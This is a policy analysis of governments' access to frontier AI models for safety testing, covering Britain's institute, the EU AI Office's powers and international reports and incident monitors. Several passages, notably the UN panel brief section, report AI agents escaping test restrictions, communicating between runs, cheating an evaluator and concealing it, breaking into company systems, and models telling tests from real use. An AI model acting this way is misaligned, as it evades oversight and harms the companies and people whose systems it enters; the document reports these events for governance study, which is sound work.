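On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. Eight days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit the model to the British institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

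The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Byrne. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it still had access to some new American models. The reason for Anthropic's decision is less certain. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says that some British officials suspected a request from Washington but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, but had said earlier that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

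On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays this account, including an unnamed senior American official's defence of the policy. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. On the record, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

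The American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American reviewers had finished with Astra first. It is unclear which models the request held back. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so by then it was too late to test those three before release.

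The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that Trump's spokespersons, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions about it. In London the next day, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, and that the announcement did not name all the models under test. The only model Narayan named comes from Google, which was not among the companies in the reported September request, so the announcement does not show that OpenAI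 and Anthropic had resumed sharing, or that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the request may have come earlier. If Mythos 5.1 was part of the same policy, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nonetheless very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

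### Why each government wants to test early

Bloomberg and Politico give different accounts of the American reasoning. According to Bloomberg, the administration wanted to be sure the models were secure before partners received them, a concern about valuable technology leaking or falling into the wrong hands. According to Politico, officials wanted time to secure American systems first. A model that finds software flaws endangers every unpatched network, and each additional tester with a version without safeguards is another possible source of a leak.

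The administration could also argue that it no longer needs foreign testers. In May 2026 the American institute agreed to testing arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. But the American institute reportedly has a far smaller budget than the British one, and if the review falls to it, waiting for the review could use up the few weeks in which a British test might still change a release.

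Britain's main argument is that AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. The argument is strongest for hacking. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and a model released in California can be used against them the same day. If American organisations got a head start on repairs, British ones would be left exposed unless the US government shared what it found. British testing also helps American users, because when the institute finds a flaw in a model's safeguards before launch, the developer can fix it for everyone.

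Britain also has less altruistic motives. The Financial Times' sources worried about national security and the economic harm of falling behind. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an honest broker between countries on AI, which would be hard to sustain if its testers saw models only after everyone else. These interests give Washington a reason to treat access as a favour it can trade, though they do not weaken the argument about shared risk.

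Britain's alignment with American priorities in 2025 did not prevent the interruptions a year later. Both countries refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in 2025, and both renamed their institutes that year. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain had turned away from its earlier safety policy to match the new American one. The head of South Korea's institute told MLex that American influence over releases such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

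### The partnership with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI testing that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- On standards, the two governments will develop compatible rules for AI security practices, so that each can recognise practices approved under the other's.
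- On information, they will share more about AI security problems. Sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.
- On technical work, their institutes will regularly exchange findings on capabilities, risks and test methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

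The information channels are the most useful addition. If the British institute finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, it may be unable to publish the details without helping attackers. A secure channel would let it warn Canada, if its agreement with the developer allows this. The same channel could carry incident reports, which the Australian government received through a public tip line.

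The two governments made a weaker commitment on staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which they promised only to explore. The announcement includes no budget, timetable or list of models, though the two institutes have already worked together in the Network's exercises. In a coordinated evaluation, one institute could test for cyber risks and the other for biological ones, or both could run the same test to check each other's results.

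The partnership cannot provide access to American models, because neither government has authority over the companies that make them. Britain's May and June 2026 agreements with Australia and Germany, which the AI Security Institute announced on its website, cannot provide it either. These arrangements share what Britain learns with more countries, so if American developers stopped sharing, all the partners would lose that source of knowledge at once.

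### What could guarantee access

A foreign tester needs the consent of both the developer and its home state. The June letter was a formal refusal by the home state, with a legal basis, a date and a named signatory, and Anthropic could publicly object to it. The September request apparently had none of these. American officials could make it without publishing a reason, and British officials could not tell at first whether Anthropic was following a government's wishes or its own. Such a request is effective largely because an order could follow it. A company has good reason to agree when the same government approves its lists of partners and has recently shown that it can shut down a product within hours.

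The table compares possible guarantees. The outcomes are inferences from how such instruments usually work, since Britain has adopted none of the last three.

| Instrument | The developer refuses | The US government asks it to refuse | The US government orders it to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement (now in use) | No access and no penalty | No access and no penalty | No access |
| Binding contract | Britain can claim for breach | The developer must break the contract or ask for a formal order | The order probably excuses the developer |
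| British statute | The developer faces penalties if the law reaches it | The developer still faces penalties | The developer cannot obey both laws and will probably obey its home state |
| Condition for selling in Britain | No British sales | No British sales | No British sales |

A fairly simple contract could improve on the present arrangement. It could fix the number of days for testing, give testers access to a version without safeguards and specify who may see the results. It would not override an export order, but it would help a developer resist an informal request from the White House, because the developer could reply that it needed a formal order to break the contract. Requiring a formal order would bring the decision into the open. But a developer has little reason to sign unless Britain offers something in return, such as government business or especially useful testing.

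A British statute would not depend on the developer's consent and could apply to every company with a sufficient presence in Britain. Parliament could also add the power to delay a dangerous launch, which the peer requested in June. But no British law can bind the US government, so an American rule would do more. Congress or the Commerce Department could, for example, create a standing exemption from export controls for named allied testers. The White House could still informally ask companies to hold back, so the rule would also need to protect companies that share their models.

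Making testing a condition of sale would keep untested models off the British market, but if a developer chose not to sell there, British testers would learn nothing about its model. The condition would have made no difference to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It also would not stop attackers abroad from using a model against British targets. Such a condition is more effective in a larger market such as the EU, because developers lose more by staying out, and EU law already gives a regulator powers to demand access.

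Some peers and experts would prefer to reduce this dependence. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. That might give public services an alternative if American suppliers withdrew, but it would provide no information about the American models that attackers might use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to put more effort into supporting commercial testers and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. This work would continue through another interruption and might give Washington a reason to avoid one. However, the institute was already supplying Inspect in September, and that did not prevent the request.

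## The EU AI Office

Unlike Britain, the European Union does not have to rely on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had legal powers to question the providers of general-purpose models, examine the models, require changes and restrict sales. By early December the Commission had announced only requests for information. It was also in dispute with lawmakers and legal experts over whether its powers cover models that a company is still testing.

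### One regulator for 27 states

Through the AI Act of 2024, the 27 member states gave the Commission direct responsibility for general-purpose models rather than linking their national authorities in a network. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without further national legislation. "AI Office" legally means the Commission itself, under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. National authorities still enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

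The Office can demand access from developers, while the institutes in the Network can only ask for it. It acts for the whole EU market, so a developer gains nothing by looking for a more lenient member state. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Critics have accused some of these authorities of being inconsistent and understaffed. Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the member states, is an older EU precedent for central supervision.

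In return, governments gave up some control. Before evaluating a model from Mistral AI, a French developer, the Office would have to consult the member states, but France could not veto the evaluation.

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks arise from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. Both sets of duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office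 could enforce them.

### From questions to fines

The Office will normally start with the mildest of the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026. This power, under Article 91, lets it ask a provider for technical documentation, reports on its models and any other information needed to show compliance. The Office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

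Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its own tests and safeguards.

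Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its obligations, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. In the most serious cases, it can order the provider to restrict sales of the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

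Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. He gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that ignore a request or deny access. Mondaq gives the full 3% for these offences and links the lower figure to Article 99, which deals with AI systems. Mondaq's account matches Article 101, which sets the same maximum for all the offences it covers.

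The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, extended the Office's role from models to some of the products built on them. The Office now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people. Inspecting a developer's headquarters in California would be difficult because EU officials have no authority of their own there.

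The Office can get information from sources other than the company itself. Employees can report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a right to complain under Article 89, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal request for information.

### The Board, the scientific panel and the staff

The member states are represented on the AI Board, which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November. The Board reviewed recent technical developments, but much of the agenda concerned industrial policy and national experience with the Act. The Board also agreed to elect its chair for two-year terms. This should give it more continuity than a chair from the EU Council presidency, which passes to another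 country every six months.

The scientific panel provides technical advice. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in universities. No more than three may be nationals of the same country. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one person from every member state and 13 from outside the EU, including Americans, Britons, Canadians and one Chinese researcher. The panel can therefore draw on expertise from China, which the Network leaves out.

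Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. Independent scientists can therefore prompt an inquiry that officials might prefer to avoid, but the Office decides whether to act. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission would rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could have helped for at most two months before those powers began. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, but the Commission's page about the meeting mentions no alert.

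Panel members and other independent experts can also carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. The Office helped run the cybersecurity tests in the Network's third joint exercise, but it will probably need outside help for a full investigation. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the Office has to compete for them with developers and other institutes.

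Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press figures are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report in The New Indian Express, gave about 125 for the whole Office. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the safety unit's present size.

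### The Code of Practice and incident reports

The Act describes many duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how a provider can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

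Signatories promise to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents under the Act whether or not they have signed. Reports to the Office do not automatically reach governments outside the EU. A country such as Australia would learn of a report only if the company or the Commission passed it on.

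The results so far are mixed. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside companies before the public knew. But OpenAI did not report an earlier case, in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted the Act required OpenAI to report that case. The duty already applied in May, but the Office could not yet enforce it.

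In November Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, was that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A reporting duty works only if companies look for incidents, so the Office also needs to know how thoroughly they search their logs.

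### What the Office has done with its powers

Before August 2026, the Office depended on voluntary access to models. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic came under pressure to provide Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the new powers began.

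In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August 2026). In one group of requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other group went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, three days after Borak's report. The date of 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is more plausible, especially as Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU.

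The exact legal force of the requests is uncertain. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision. For AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a false answer. For models, Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request and does not distinguish between the two kinds. The uncertainty has had little practical effect so far because the developers of the most advanced models replied.

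In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk adds that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

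Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a market restriction, a finding of a breach or a fine under these powers.

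The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, at a similar pace. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A similar delay would matter more in AI because developers release new models every few months, and the Office could rule on a model that its provider has already replaced.

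### How far market access reaches

The Office can put pressure on foreign developers because they want European customers. Suppose a company earns 20% of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, while leaving the market would cost the company 20% of its revenue every year, so it would usually rather cooperate than leave. A company that earned only 2% of its revenue in the EU might decide to leave.

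A developer can also keep one model out of the EU while still selling others there, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Office then has no sales of that model to restrict. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond to enforcement by shutting down the affected model and switching to another.

A developer's home government can also interfere with testing. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but after the American export control orders it took months for the EU to test the model, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. EU law, like a British statute, could not override an American order.

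Article 2 of the Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves out some of the uses that other governments may worry about most. Member states kept control over national security when they gave the Commission its other powers, and they are unlikely to give it up for AI alone.

Political pressure may also limit what the Office does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The EU official quoted by AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against them because Europe depends on their technology. Taking a popular American model off the market would escalate such a dispute far more than a binding request would.

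### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The Commission says the rules are "fully fit for purpose", and Virkkunen told Reuters in October that they were sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Commission makes two arguments for applying them to the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. The first is that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Regnier made the second to AFP, saying that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and the EU's internal market is affected.

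Critics point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the wording. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

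The table applies the two positions to four cases. The entries are inferences from the public arguments, since no court has ruled on the point.

| Case | On the Commission's reading | On the critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU causes harm | Covered | Covered |
| A model causes harm in a test, and the provider later sells it in the EU | Covered from the start of its large pre-training run | The provider must have dealt with the risks by the time of sale, but the test itself is not covered |
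| A model that the company never sells breaks into an EU firm's systems | Covered if the effect on the internal market is sufficient | Not covered |
| A model that the company never sells breaks into systems outside the EU only | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The Commission's case is strongest for models that a developer later sells, because it can treat an escape during testing as evidence of poor risk management. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case is weaker for a model that the company never releases, since the definition seems to exclude it however much damage it does. If the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was such a model, the Act would probably not have applied on either reading.

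Critics see other gaps that would remain even if the Commission won this argument. The EU shelved plans for separate AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm caused by their tools. Benifei agrees with the Commission that the Office has strong powers over models on the market, but told AFP that it has far too few staff to match the risks. Pandit wants regulators to spell out what they could require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

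An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, which Uuk summarises, focuses on verification. Many of the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already provides a legal basis for some of these checks. If the Office evaluated even one model and compared its findings with the provider's, it would have some evidence of how reliable those declarations are.

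## International reports, forecasts and incident records on AI

States that cannot demand access to a model can still share what they know about it. Two international groups of scientists now review the evidence on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, keeps a public record of AI incidents. Reviewing evidence and recording incidents require less trust between states than testing models jointly.

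### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the series to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI and its risks. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The British state owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplies nine of the 14 named members of the secretariat, while Mila, a research institute in Montreal, supplies the other five. Britain therefore seems to pay much of the cost, and the series would be at risk if a British government lost interest in it.

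The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations, prepare the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and a panel of national nominees. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

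The published list of nominating bodies includes 29 countries and three international organisations. China is on the list but the United States is not, whereas the Network includes the United States but not China. Many American researchers wrote or reviewed parts of the report, but a US official who disliked a finding could point out that nobody nominated by the United States had reviewed it.

Nominees give technical feedback but have no veto. Where the evidence conflicts, the writers describe the range of plausible outcomes and the gaps in knowledge. They make no policy recommendations. The text carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. This arrangement lets the writers publish findings that a government dislikes, but it also means that no government has committed itself to those findings and that readers cannot easily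 tell which experts disagreed with them.

In the year between the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. The report concluded that annual editions could not keep pace with the field, and added two shorter updates in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards.

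The second edition also has a narrower focus on risks from the most capable models. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the newer UN panel. It finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which matters for joint testing because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

### Three paths to 2030

The second edition draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. It describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or stop, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The executive summary gives no probabilities for these paths.

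The UN panel's first report found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. If agents could reliably do half an hour of human work in early 2026 and that length doubles every *d* months, after four years they can do 0.5 × 2<sup>48/*d*</sup> hours of human work. The table gives the results, which differ widely. They are simple extrapolations, not forecasts by either body.

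| Progress after early 2026 | Length of task in early 2030 |
|---|---:|
| None | 30 minutes |
| One doubling a year | 8 hours |
| One doubling every seven months | About 58 hours |
| One doubling every four months | About 2,050 hours, or a year of full-time work |

The last two rows use the two ends of the UN panel's range and differ by a factor of 35. A government cannot prepare equally well for an agent that replaces a week and a half of work and one that replaces a year of work. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

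A range of outcomes fairly reflects this uncertainty, but probabilities would help a government more, because it could weigh the cost of preparing for each outcome against its likelihood. Probabilities would also let someone check later how accurate the forecasts were, as the European weather centre routinely does. The more specific AI forecasts first appeared in the 2026 edition, so they have almost no track record yet.

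### The UN scientific panel

In September 2024, a temporary UN advisory group proposed a body of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel must produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and present it at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may also write briefs on urgent subjects and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It cannot make rules or enforce standards, and its mandate excludes military AI.

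More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The Secretary-General chose a list of candidates for their expertise, with attention to geography, gender and government nominations, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio's election gives the two scientific bodies a common leader, which should help them avoid duplicating work but makes their judgements less independent of each other.

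No more than two panel members may share a nationality. This rule gives smaller countries a voice that they lack in the AI industry. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel found that the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Their nationals can hold at most 10% of the panel's seats. The panel therefore gives more representation to countries that use AI than to those that build it, and it has few members with recent experience inside the leading American or Chinese laboratories.

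The FAQ gives no budget or source of funds. Staff from the UN technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO run the secretariat, so existing UN bodies bear at least part of the cost. The secretariat provides administrative and other support but does not direct the science.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after its members first met. The report contained few precise forecasts. The panel expected AI to shift towards agents in the near term, when shortages of energy and good data could limit growth. In the longer term, it expected self-improving AI to be embedded in the economy.

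Ressa told reporters that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. Yet the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a mandate that also includes documenting disagreements. The high threshold protects the panel from accusations of alarmism, but warnings about a new technology often start with a minority of researchers, and a consensus rule may exclude those warnings until they are widely known.

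The panel also has limited access to evidence. It reviews existing research and has no right to inspect a model or a company's logs. Its preliminary report found that many safety tools depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. He can only invite them, since they have no duty to respond.

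### The September brief on loss of human control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face. According to the brief, between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

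The central argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In the first, an AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the question, and better training usually reduces such errors. In the second, called misalignment, the system competently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Misalignment gets worse as a system becomes more capable, because the system can better find loopholes and conceal what it does. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's conclusion that the attack was a documented example of misalignment, in which the agents together pursued a goal that nobody had assigned.

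The panel gives two possible explanations for why this happened. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide their actions. Better isolation would largely solve the first problem, but it might solve the second only until agents learned to plan around it.

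The incident fits both readings, since the agents needed both a gap in the defences and a reason to use it. Bengio described this as three conditions coming together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. One attack cannot establish how common misaligned goals are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) nonetheless states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This is less cautious than the brief, because the members do not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

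The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anything the companies left out could therefore also be missing from the brief. Its most useful point for governments is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations.

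### How far the climate comparison holds

The UN panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to climate change, according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). It works much faster than the IPCC, which published its fifth full assessment in 2013 and 2014 and its sixth between 2021 and 2023, with special reports in between. Both AI bodies publish full reports about once a year. The UN panel issued its brief on Hugging Face about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

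Scientists write the main IPCC reports, but government delegates must agree on the wording of each summary for policymakers line by line. No government approves the text of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN does not review or approve the findings of its scientific panel on AI.

Line-by-line approval is slow and gives each government a chance to soften a sentence. If the UN panel had used it, the United States could have contested every statement about OpenAI in the September brief, and the brief would probably not have appeared that month. But approval also makes it hard for a minister to dismiss a climate finding that officials from the same country accepted, and it lets negotiators start from agreed facts. The AI bodies gave up these benefits for speed and independence. This seems sensible while the evidence changes every few months, but it allows a government to praise a report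 and then ignore it.

The comparison between an AI panel and the IPCC is weakest on access to data. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and atmospheric gases without an oil company's permission, but AI scientists often need the developer's permission to examine the systems they study. An AI panel with the IPCC's authority and procedures would therefore still know less about AI than the IPCC does about climate.

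### How the OECD collects incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor looks for harm that has already reached the news. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm, it is a hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated daily procedure:

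1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event.
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if the models first took it for an incident.
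4. Another model writes a summary from the three highest-ranked articles, adds details such as the country and type of harm, and merges the event with similar ones.

The monitor processes about 1,000 AI events a day. The OECD puts the number of incidents and hazards it finds at around 10 a day in one part of its description and 30 in another, so the yearly total could be about 3,700 or about 11,000. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate case, which would inflate the count for a long-running story.

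The OECD says that it does not verify the news reports in its incident monitor and that they cover only some of the world's incidents. It labels the monitor a test version. The OECD also notes on the monitor's main page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because the share also falls if journalists write more about products and stock prices.

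Governments would need a common format to add their own reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the OECD's portal for product recalls. It keeps 29, mainly those that appeared in at least three schemes, and makes seven mandatory. The criteria cover the date and description of the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model, and the system's task and degree of autonomy.

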